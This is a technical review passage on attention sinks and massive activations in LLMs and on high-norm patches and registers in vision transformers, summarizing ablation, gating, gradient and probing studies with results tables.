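Zeroing four values in a trained LLaMA2-7B destroys its predictions, but the model's other weights were learned with those values present and may depend on them even if a transformer could have done without them. Training a new model from random weights under a changed design avoids this problem because every weight can adjust. If the new model lacks large values or sinks and predicts text equally well, a transformer doesn't need them for that level of performance. Whatever the new model uses instead is also evidence about what the large values and sinks were doing.

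Equal perplexity is still limited evidence, because two models can predict text equally well on average but differ in rarer skills, and one design change often alters several things at once.

### Learned parameters as substitutes

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in which every head had an additional key k′ and an additional value v′. Both were learned parameters, the same for every text. At token i, the head's output was

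a′(i) v′ + Σ a(i,j) v(j)

where a single softmax, over the usual logits and the extra logit q(i) · k′ / √(key length), set all the weights. Massive activations did not form in these models.

This supports reading the vector v′ as a constant, but not its weight a′(i), which depends on the query and on how well the other tokens match it. In the gate formula for a head with a sink, output = b + g · (m − b), v′ replaces b, while g still changes from token to token. A learned parameter can therefore replace the spike token's key and value, but the sink's contribution still varies.

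Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters each in the same way, except that one began every training text with a learned sink token. That model needed only this token in its cache to stay stable on long texts, whereas the standard model needed several of the first tokens. The sink remains in this design, but it always falls on the same first token. That token's vector is identical in every text, so an analyst could compute it once and store it.

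### Ablations in a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows some of their results.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
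| Extra normalization with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head dimension 32 instead of 128 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
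| Loss only at positions 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

In the baseline, each block receives a normalized input but adds its output to the residual stream without rescaling it. The extra normalization rescales the output before it is added. An entry of a normalized vector with 4,096 dimensions can't exceed 64 before the learned scale is applied, which makes it hard for a single block to write a value in the thousands. With this change, the largest value fell to 520, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

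DynamicTanh applies a tanh function to each entry separately, so one huge entry can't shrink the others and turn a token's vector into a near-constant one. With DynamicTanh, the largest value fell to 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this model still uses the first token as a stable reference point, without relying on size. Massive activations may well cause the sinks in a trained LLaMA model, but a transformer can learn sinks without them.

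The variant with query-key normalization applies the input normalization only to queries and keys, and its largest value was just 92. The paper infers that the large values exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Training may instead have kept spikes small because, without normalization, they would enter the value vectors at full size.

The large values don't require the feed-forward amplifier either. In a model made only of attention blocks, the largest value still reached 637 because many layers each added a little. The amplifier is more efficient because it can write the whole value in one step.

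Head dimension had the strongest effect of the architectural settings. A head with 8 dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others, and only 4.1% of such heads had sinks. Smaller heads also reduce the model's total attention capacity, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a second series with the total held fixed. The sink ratio still rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256, which shows that the size of each head matters and not just the total.

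The training settings moved the large values and the sinks in different directions. Without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, the largest value tripled while the sink ratio fell. Doubling the training text lowered the largest value and raised the sink ratio. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio a robust proxy for healthy optimization, since poor learning rates lowered it. But in one of their own runs, keeping the learning rate nearly constant raised the sink ratio to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7.

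Each setting has a single reported figure, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise.

### Which positions the training loss covers

The last three rows of the table vary the positions at which the model had to predict the next token. Extending the range from 256 to 4,096 positions barely changed the sink ratio. Leaving out the first 1,023 positions cut the ratio from 46.0% to 13.0% without worsening perplexity.

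The paper concludes that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words, and that this matters mainly in short contexts. It is not obvious why it would matter less in long ones. A head that needs only the last few words has to ignore far more text at position 3,000 than at position 30, so it should need a sink at least as much at the later position. The result is also hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account, under which longer contexts should strengthen sinks.

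A much smaller experiment also suggests that the training loss affects attention sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters to find a value hidden in a sequence of filler symbols. The first token received 31.6% of attention on average when the loss covered every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%, although both figures are only modestly above the 25% a model would get by returning any value it had seen.

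This fits the "do nothing" argument. If a position doesn't count towards the loss, a head does no harm by adding irrelevant content there, so training never pushes it towards a sink. In a calibration run with one seed, the sink also grew when Rizwan and colleagues made the filler harder to predict. The first token got 9.5% of attention when 15% of the filler positions were random, and 43.8% when half were.

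The sinks varied widely between runs, however. Three runs that differed only in their random seed put 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of attention on the first token. When the loss was computed only on the answer, all three seeds put about 5% there.

### Attention weights that need not sum to one

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit separately into a weight between 0 and 1, and did not normalize the weights to sum to 1. A head's weights can then all be near zero at once. Models trained this way, with up to 1 billion parameters, did not develop sinks. This is consistent with the necessity theorems, which apply only to weights with a guaranteed minimum sum.

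Further training can also weaken sinks in an already trained model. Sparse post-training penalizes the model for the number of tokens its heads attend to, and it nearly removed attention to the first token in GPT-2's later layers.

### Gated attention

Another option is to keep softmax and multiply the head's output by a learned factor. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write the gate as

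Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Y is the output of the attention heads, X is the normalized vector of the token that is attending, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate passes 1.8% of an output entry when the corresponding entry of XW is −4, and 98.2% when it is 4. When a head has nothing useful to add, the gate can therefore suppress its output, whichever tokens the head attends to.

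They compared more than 30 variants. The main series used mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. These models have 15 billion parameters but use only 2.54 billion for each token. In the table below, the largest value is each layer's maximum, averaged over layers, and the first-token column gives that token's average share of attention. This share is a different measure from the sink ratio, and it is a coincidence that the two baselines are close (46.7% here and 46.0% above).

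| Gate | Average gate value | Largest value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per output dimension | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
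| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate removes the sink only if it depends on the attending token, differs between heads, and can close. A gate on the value vectors fails because it depends instead on the token that receives the attention. It reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

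The lower perplexity is weaker evidence that sinks are harmful. A gate whose values could not fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still gave nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity (0.126 of 0.265). Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise act as a single low-rank matrix. Normalizing each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847.

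Gates helped more clearly with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended two 1.7-billion-parameter models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-context test and the ungated one scored 31.65. Before the extension, they scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens (79.77 and 79.50). Sinks seem to do little harm at the lengths a model was trained on, but they may adapt badly when the extension method changes how positions affect attention.

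### What the gate does to a sink's contribution

A sink contributes the same value vector to every token in a text, scaled by that token's attention to the sink, so its contribution forms a single pattern across tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) analyzes gates by how much of this pattern they let through.

Let s be the column of weights, scaled to length 1, and let u be the sink's direction in the head's output. If Γ(i) is the gate at token i, the remaining share of the pattern's squared size is

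α = Σ s(i)² |Γ(i) u|²

A gate of 0.1 at every token gives α = 0.01. Gate values lie between 0 and 1, so α can't exceed 1 for any gate or pattern. The theorem therefore can't show that gates act on sinks in particular.

Kim and colleagues took measurements before and after the gates in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters. The gates shrank all patterns by similar proportions, leaving those closely aligned with sinks at 4.7% of their raw size and the rest at 4.4%. When the researchers standardized each output dimension to remove changes that affect all tokens alike, sink-aligned patterns kept 74.0% of their strength and other patterns kept 94.5%. These figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0% when they replaced each token's gate vector with the average of its values. The stronger effect on sinks therefore depends on gates that treat output dimensions differently.

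### A replication and a conflicting small study

Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the gate experiments in their 7-billion-parameter setting and separated the effect of having a gate from the effect of what controls it.

| What controls the gate | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current residual stream | One per output dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
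| Current residual stream | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current residual stream | One per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per output dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Position in the text | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates removed most of the sinks only when they read the current residual stream and each head had at least one gate. A gate that received the word but not its context still left a sink ratio of 31.1%. The paper concludes that sinks act as implicit gates whose setting depends on the preceding text. If sinks only supplied a constant, a fixed gate or one based on position should have replaced them better.

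Rizwan and colleagues got a different result in their million-parameter models. Adding a gate cut the largest value from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention on the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. They call the effect on sinks inconclusive because first-token attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across the three ungated runs.

The two studies differ in how far their gates closed. The gate values averaged 0.686 in the smaller study, compared with 0.116 in the large model trained by Qiu and colleagues. The position of the gate can't explain the disagreement, because both gates were on the attention output, with a separate value for each dimension. When Qiu and colleagues restricted their gate to values above 0.5, it averaged 0.653 and the sink also remained. A head can't shut off its output with a gate that stays this open, so it still needs a sink.

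It is less certain why the small model's gates stayed open. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to brief training. They trained the model for 1,500 steps, with 16 sequences of 96 tokens per step, for a total of about 2.3 million tokens. The mixture-of-experts models were trained on 400 billion. But the small model is also much smaller than those models, and no experiment varied size and training time separately. The small study is therefore weak evidence against gates in large models.

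### Why training makes the values large

Once a spike dominates its token's vector, further growth hardly changes the model's predictions, because normalization removes the spike's size. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the cause of this growth in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. A gradient measures how the loss would change if a number in the network changed slightly, and training uses it to update the weights.

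The same attention weights that carry values forward also carry gradients backward. If y(t) is a head's output at token t and G(t) is the gradient there, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

∇v(s) = Σ a(t,s) G(t), summed over all tokens t that can see s

If 2,048 tokens each give half their attention to the first token, the weights on that token total 1,024, compared with an average of 1 per token. If the gradients G(t) share a common part, the first token receives 1,024 times that part. If the gradients are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum grows only with the square root of the summed squared weights, which is about 23 here. Chen and colleagues prove bounds that cover both cases.

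They use the term "gradient sink" for a token where gradients accumulate. In four released language models and in their own smaller ones, they compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100.

Normalization also affects gradients on their way back to the residual stream. For root-mean-square normalization,

|gradient before normalization| ≤ (largest learned scale / rms) · |gradient after normalization|

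where rms is the root mean square of the token's vector. For the spike token in LLaMA2-7B, the rms was about 46.4. With a learned scale of 1, at most 2.2% of the gradient gets through. A large vector is therefore an effective brake on the gradients that a sink collects.

This only shows that large values could serve as a brake. To test whether they grow for that reason, Chen and colleagues gave their models another brake, called V-scale. It multiplies each value vector v by

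|v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is learned for each head. Sinks usually have short value vectors. If |v|² is one-ninth of C, the factor is 0.1, and V-scale reduces gradients to 10% in directions at right angles to v and to 28% along v. If |v|² is nine times C, gradients pass almost unchanged. V-scale leaves the computation of the attention weights alone, so heads can still form sinks.

In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's large vectors clearly shrank, but its sinks remained. The results were similar in a 1-billion-parameter model, which scored about as well as its baseline on standard tests.

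V-scale also shrinks value vectors in the forward pass, which might have caused the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 300-million-parameter control that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. This model also kept substantial sinks and had much smaller massive activations. Changing the gradients on the value path is enough to suppress massive activations, at least in small LLaMA-like models.

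The account can also explain why the value gates studied by Qiu and colleagues, like V-scale, lowered the large values but left much of the sink. Both reduce gradients on the value path. Kim and colleagues point out that a gate on the attention output reduces the same gradients, because each G(t) passes back through the gate before it reaches the sink. They report that models without gates develop first-token attention and a dominant first-token vector during training, while gated models develop much less of both.

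The loss-position experiments are harder to explain this way. When the loss left out the first 1,023 positions, the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but the largest value grew tenfold, to 38,470. Weaker sinks should collect smaller gradients and need less damping. The sink ratio counts only heads above a cutoff, so the remaining sinks may still have collected large gradients, but nobody has measured gradients in those models.

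### Birth, growth and consolidation

The brake explanation covers why large values are useful, but not what stops them from growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed the values through training. They trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and analyzed released Pythia training checkpoints.

The random seed determines which dimensions carry the large values. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds had no dimension in common among their three largest. In the main run, the three dimensions that were largest at the end of training had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they were the same for ten unrelated texts. An analyst can therefore treat the dimensions as fixed for one model, but has to find them again for every newly trained model.

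Growth depends on weight decay. From a checkpoint near the peak, McClendon and colleagues continued training a model with and without it. The median activation on the sink token kept rising without decay. With decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate, and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. In a separate series, they varied the decay coefficient λ and found that

peak size ∝ λ^(−1/2)

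so four times as much decay halves the peak. With no decay, the largest value had no peak within the run. The 7-billion-parameter ablation points the same way, with a largest value of 12,275 without decay and 3,818 with it.

Their explanation is a balance. Let w be the weights that write to the large dimension, and m the size of the activation. Training stretches w along its own direction, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to λ|w|. Growth stops when the two are equal. If m is proportional to |w| and the stretching force varies as m^q, then at the peak

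m^q ∝ λ m, which gives m ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q))

The measured exponent of about −1/2 requires q = −1, which means the force weakens as the activation grows. But McClendon and colleagues obtained q from this same measurement, so the balance describes the result without independently predicting it.

The force also depends on the optimizer. The raw gradients on these weights were far too weak to offset weight decay. The AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which amplifies small gradients that persist. The force exceeded the decay only after this step.

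The balance doesn't explain the decline after the peak. In the 51-million-parameter model, |w| rose from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, while the activation per unit of |w| fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues leave the reason for this fall open. Multiplying the figures gives activations of about 45 and 37, well below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation. They selected the largest value in each model instead of applying that threshold.

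Later in training, the large values concentrate in fewer dimensions. In Pythia-410m, the three largest dimensions held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The dimensions can partly compensate for one another's removal, so removing only the largest one will underestimate their combined effect.

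### Gates and learned sink terms in released models

Some released models now include these changes. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gates its attention output, according to Kim and colleagues. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and has no softmax.

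OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models keep softmax but add a learned term to its denominator in each head. The term absorbs attention without contributing a value vector. In the gate formula, this sets b to zero and makes the sink's logit c a learned parameter, so the head can output almost nothing without using a real token as a sink.

Measurements from LLaMA2 may not carry over to such models. In Kimi K3, the effect of the gates is unknown because its technical report gives benchmark scores but no figures for sinks or large values, as Rizwan and colleagues note.

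## High-norm patches and registers in vision transformers

Register tokens in vision transformers are an older counterpart to the learned sink terms in gpt-oss. Darcet and colleagues added them in 2023 so that the networks would stop overwriting real patches. Researchers still disagree about what registers do. They contain information about the image, but on most tasks tested so far, a model works just as well when its registers hold the same values for every image.

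### From pixels to patch tokens

A vision transformer with 14-pixel patches cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values, which a learned matrix turns into a token vector. The network adds a vector for the patch's position in the grid to each token and puts a class token, [CLS], in front of the patches. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information through attention. A simple classifier uses its final vector to classify the image. Dense prediction tasks, such as segmentation (labeling every part of the image) and depth estimation, use the patch vectors instead, so each patch vector has to describe its own part of the image.

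A few high-norm patches can harm attention maps and dense predictions. An attention map shows how much attention [CLS] gives to each patch. If several background patches receive most of it, the object becomes too faint to see in the map. In dense prediction, a patch vector that no longer describes its own location produces an error there. LOST, the object-finding method that exposed the problem in DINOv2, links patches with similar vectors, starts from the patch with the fewest links and grows a region around it. It may start from a background patch if that patch's vector is unlike its neighbors'.

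### Where high-norm patches appear

Darcet and colleagues found about six high-norm patches per 256 in the largest DINOv2 model. In that 40-layer model, the norms of these patches rise above those of the other patches around layer 15. The high-norm patches appear only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest have them.

Factors other than size also affect whether high-norm patches appear. DINOv2 has them and its predecessor DINO does not, though both learn from images without labels. DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, have them even at the smaller "base" size. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training cause them.

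"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared each patch with its four neighbors before the first layer had processed it. The patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbors, as in a plain sky or wall. They were also more common near the borders of the image, where photographs tend to show background.

Part of the outliers' spatial pattern came from how the original DINOv2 code resized its grid of position vectors. During training, the code shrank the grid without antialiasing, the smoothing that normally accompanies resizing, and the outliers clustered in vertical stripes. The stripes vanished when Darcet and colleagues added antialiasing. An outlier's location therefore depends on the position vectors as well as on the image.

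### What probes recover

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors from the largest DINOv2 model. The probes identified a patch's exact grid position 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% of the time for high-norm patches, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 grid steps. The error in reconstructing a patch's own pixels was also higher for high-norm patches, at 25.23 compared with 18.38 for ordinary ones.

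The results were reversed when a probe had to classify the whole image from one token:

| Dataset | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday categories) | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4% | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car models | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Bird species | 91.3% | 18.6% | 84.9% |

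The advantage is small on ImageNet and very large for aircraft, cars and birds. An ordinary patch may be enough to recognize a dog but not to tell two similar aircraft apart.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognize redundant patches and reuses them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support only the storage part, because they show that a classifier trained afterwards can read the information, but not that later layers of the network read it.

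### Registers and their effects

Registers sit next to the class token in the input and pass through every layer. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers. Each table cell gives the result without registers, then with them. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the object-discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST locates an object correctly.

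| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7; 84.7 | 38.9; 39.1 | 0.511; 0.512 | 11.7; 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2; 78.1 | 26.6; 26.7 | 0.702; 0.661 | 38.8; 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3; 84.8 | 46.6; 47.9 | 0.378; 0.366 | 35.3; 55.4 |

Registers removed the high-norm patches from all three models. Accuracy hardly changed, and dense prediction improved slightly in most cases. The large gains were in object discovery, although DINOv2 still scored below the original DINO's 61.9. A single register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but Darcet and colleagues used four, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

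OpenCLIP is the exception in object discovery. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors from an attention block, and even without registers, outliers appeared only in the keys and queries, not in these values. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the value matrix maps the outlying part of the vector to zero. If so, a head can attend to an outlier patch without receiving its large component, much as in the "no-op" account of sinks in language models.

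Both the high norms and the image information moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe that classified aircraft models scored 73.3% on high-norm patches and 15.5% on ordinary ones. In a model with one register, it scored 71.1% on the register and 14.5% on ordinary patches.

### The case for fixed biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined the same tokens for massive activations. They found fewer than four very large values per image in the "large" versions of CLIP (OpenAI's image-and-caption model) and DINOv2. These values were always in the same dimensions but on different patches from image to image, and their sizes stayed close to their averages over 1,000 images. A third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its dimension 927 was large on every token, more like an ordinary bias.

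In CLIP, zeroing the two largest values at layer 13, where massive activations first appear, significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy. Setting them to their averages had a negligible effect, as in LLaMA2.

They then tested registers directly, using the largest DINOv2 model that has them. All its massive activations were in one of the four registers, register 3, which also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer. After every layer, they replaced the full vectors of all four registers with averages over 10,000 training images. This is a clean test because registers, unlike high-norm patches, have fixed positions in the sequence.

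| DINOv2 with registers | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, averaged registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

An averaged register contains no information about the current image, so the model doesn't need that information in its registers to classify ImageNet images. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that registers act as learned biases. They found the same for the extra token in MAE models, where averaging it changed none of the three accuracies.

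Classification alone can't settle the matter, because [CLS] may already hold everything a classifier needs. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) added two tasks that use patch vectors, segmentation and correspondence (matching patches between two images). It also added two kinds of replacement for the registers, random noise with the same mean and variance as real registers and the registers of a different image. The table gives percentages for small versions of DINOv2 with registers and its successor DINOv3, in that order.

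| Registers | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3; 62.0 | 69.1; 78.9 | 71.3; 78.5 |
| Set to zero | 48.4; 25.4 | 64.3; 57.8 | 61.7; 47.6 |
| Averages | 67.0; 62.1 | 68.8; 78.8 | 71.6; 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0; 62.0 | 68.7; 78.7 | 71.5; 78.6 |
| From another image | 67.8; 62.0 | 68.5; 78.6 | 71.2; 78.6 |

Only zeroing the registers hurt performance much. Registers from another image worked about as well as the image's own, even though Parodi and colleagues shuffled them separately at each layer. The method can detect dependence on content, since replacing [CLS] with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level. The base-sized models gave the same results.

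However, these models are small, and Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches in DINOv2 at the small and base sizes. Registers may function differently in small models than in large ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested classification at the large and giant sizes, but there is no equivalent test for segmentation or correspondence.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the source of the outliers and found a way to move them in an already trained model. In OpenCLIP's base model, high-norm patches first appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons (its intermediate units) were consistently very active on these patches. In the large DINOv2 model, the outliers appear at layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons showed this pattern.

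They call these units register neurons and find them in three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a cutoff (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For each neuron up to about the layer where outliers first appear, average its activation over the marked patches.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages: 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

Jiang and colleagues add one extra token, called a test-time register, that starts as a vector of zeros. At each register neuron, they copy the highest activation across all tokens to the extra token and set the neuron's activation to zero on every other token. The outliers' high norm and the attention they receive then move to the extra token. Jiang and colleagues could also place outliers on any patches they chose, for example in a heart shape.

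Random neurons given the same high activations did not have this effect. The difference comes from the register neurons' output weights, which are large in a few shared dimensions, including 408 and 579 in OpenCLIP, much like the columns of W_down that write spikes in language models.

Deleting the outliers instead of moving them lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving them preserved the accuracy of the large DINOv2 model and brought most of the benefits of trained registers:

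| Large DINOv2 model | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (NYUd) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Segmentation from attention maps | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences between the last two columns may have other causes. In OpenCLIP, the score for segmentation from attention maps rose from 34.7 to 40.0. Object discovery hardly changed, as Darcet and colleagues had found with trained registers. Adding a test-time register to the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B did not change its average score of 46.2 over eight benchmarks, but it removed stray spots from the model's attention to the image.

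Another experiment tested how an outlier affects the content of the patch where it appears. CLIP can misclassify a photographed object that has the wrong label written on it, and this attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the written text, the attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time, about the same as when they covered the text with a uniform color (7.6%). The patch's own content therefore seems to be lost and not copied elsewhere, which agrees with the poor results of the position and pixel probes.

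### How a near-constant token can contain image information

A test-time register starts with no image content, yet a probe on its final vector reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet. This matched the result for the original outliers, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a patch from the center of the image. Initializing the token with random values or the average patch made almost no difference.

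The likely explanation is that the token collects image information after it becomes an outlier. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a register or high-norm patch can attend to the whole image, and each later layer adds some of what it gathers. The first token of a language model can attend only to itself. Other tokens may still receive little of this information, because normalization shrinks all the small entries in a vector that contains a few huge ones. Jiang and colleagues use this shrinkage to explain why the token is insensitive to its starting values. A probe can compensate by learning large weights for the small entries.

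On this account, the two readings are compatible, because a register can contain a good summary of the image and still serve the other tokens mainly as a constant. The probes of Darcet and colleagues measure what a token contains, while the replacement tests measure what the rest of the model uses from it.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues found further evidence that the summary is redundant in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They trained ImageNet classifiers on [CLS] and the average patch, then added the registers as input. Accuracy went from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small DINOv2 model, from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one.

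However, the outliers may not all work the same way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model by the length of the sink's value vector and the pattern of what the sink adds to other tokens. Some sinks act as a "no-op". Zeroing their value vectors, or swapping in those of other sinks, had little effect on the final patch vectors, but giving them an ordinary patch's value vector was disruptive. Other sinks broadcast, meaning they add a sizable shared vector to many tokens. Zeroing their value vectors changed the final patch vectors substantially, so the shared vector matters, but zeroing alone can't show whether it varies with the image.

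### What registers encode

Classification, correspondence and segmentation all depend on what is in the picture and where. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested image reconstruction, which also depends on color and texture. They trained decoders to rebuild an image from the output of a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 model. One decoder received all the patch vectors, and the other also received four registers.

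The registers improved reconstruction modestly. Squared pixel error fell by 3.28% with DINOv2 and 2.96% with DINOv3. FID, a standard measure of how far the rebuilt images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), fell from 0.521 to 0.472 with DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 with DINOv3. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some color and texture but lost most objects and spatial detail.

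Linear probes gave similar results. Adding registers to the average patch vector raised the R² for predicting an image's mean color from 0.735 to 0.820. When the probe received every patch vector separately, adding registers raised R² from 0.573 to 0.663. Drexlin and colleagues note that earlier sparse-dictionary work on DINOv2 had linked registers to illumination, blur and style.

They also swapped registers while keeping the patches fixed. With registers from a recolored copy of the same image, the average color of the output moved about halfway towards the new color. In 19 of 20 swaps between different scenes, brightness moved towards that of the image that supplied the registers.

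Replacing registers with averages can make image reconstruction worse. Drexlin and colleagues trained a small network to predict each image's registers from its patches. A fixed decoder rebuilt images best with the real registers, less well with the predicted ones, and worst with average or shuffled registers. Because the predictions worked better than averages, much of the register content is recoverable from the patches, which means it is partly redundant.

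Parodi and colleagues tested whether the vision model itself needs image-specific registers, while Drexlin and colleagues trained a new network to read those registers, so their findings don't contradict each other. If color or lighting matters, an analyst who subtracts the average register should keep the remainder.

Other recent work uses the information in registers. *YARD* (2026) feeds registers to vision-language models as a deliberately coarse view of the image, which helps suppress descriptions of things that are not in it. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses them to guide image generation. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for sequences of images, uses registers to exchange information between frames and keeps them for later tasks. Registers in such a model need to vary with the input, so results from DINOv2 may not apply to them.

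### Five claims retested across architectures

Baxevanakis and colleagues retested five claims from the original register study on several sizes of DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. They also tested Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, and PVT, which reduces image resolution in stages. The original study had not covered these two hierarchical designs.

Artifacts in attention maps were high-norm tokens in the giant DINOv2 model, but this does not hold in general. In the large model, some patches received heavy attention without having a high norm in the output. This mismatch may be due to when the norms were measured. The last layer's attention map depends on the vectors that enter that layer, while Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the norms of the vectors that leave it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the massive activations in the large DINOv2 model are gone from the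 final output, so the last layer may remove them after they have attracted attention.

High-norm tokens emerge in large models, but small models can have them too, including the small DeiT-III, the base OpenCLIP, and Swin and PVT models with fewer than 90 million parameters. The base OpenCLIP model had higher norms than the much larger "huge" version. The small and base DINOv2 models had no high-norm tokens.

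**High-norm patches occur where the image is redundant.** Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for the giant DINOv2, a medium DeiT-III and the base OpenCLIP. The tendency was slight in Swin and absent in PVT.

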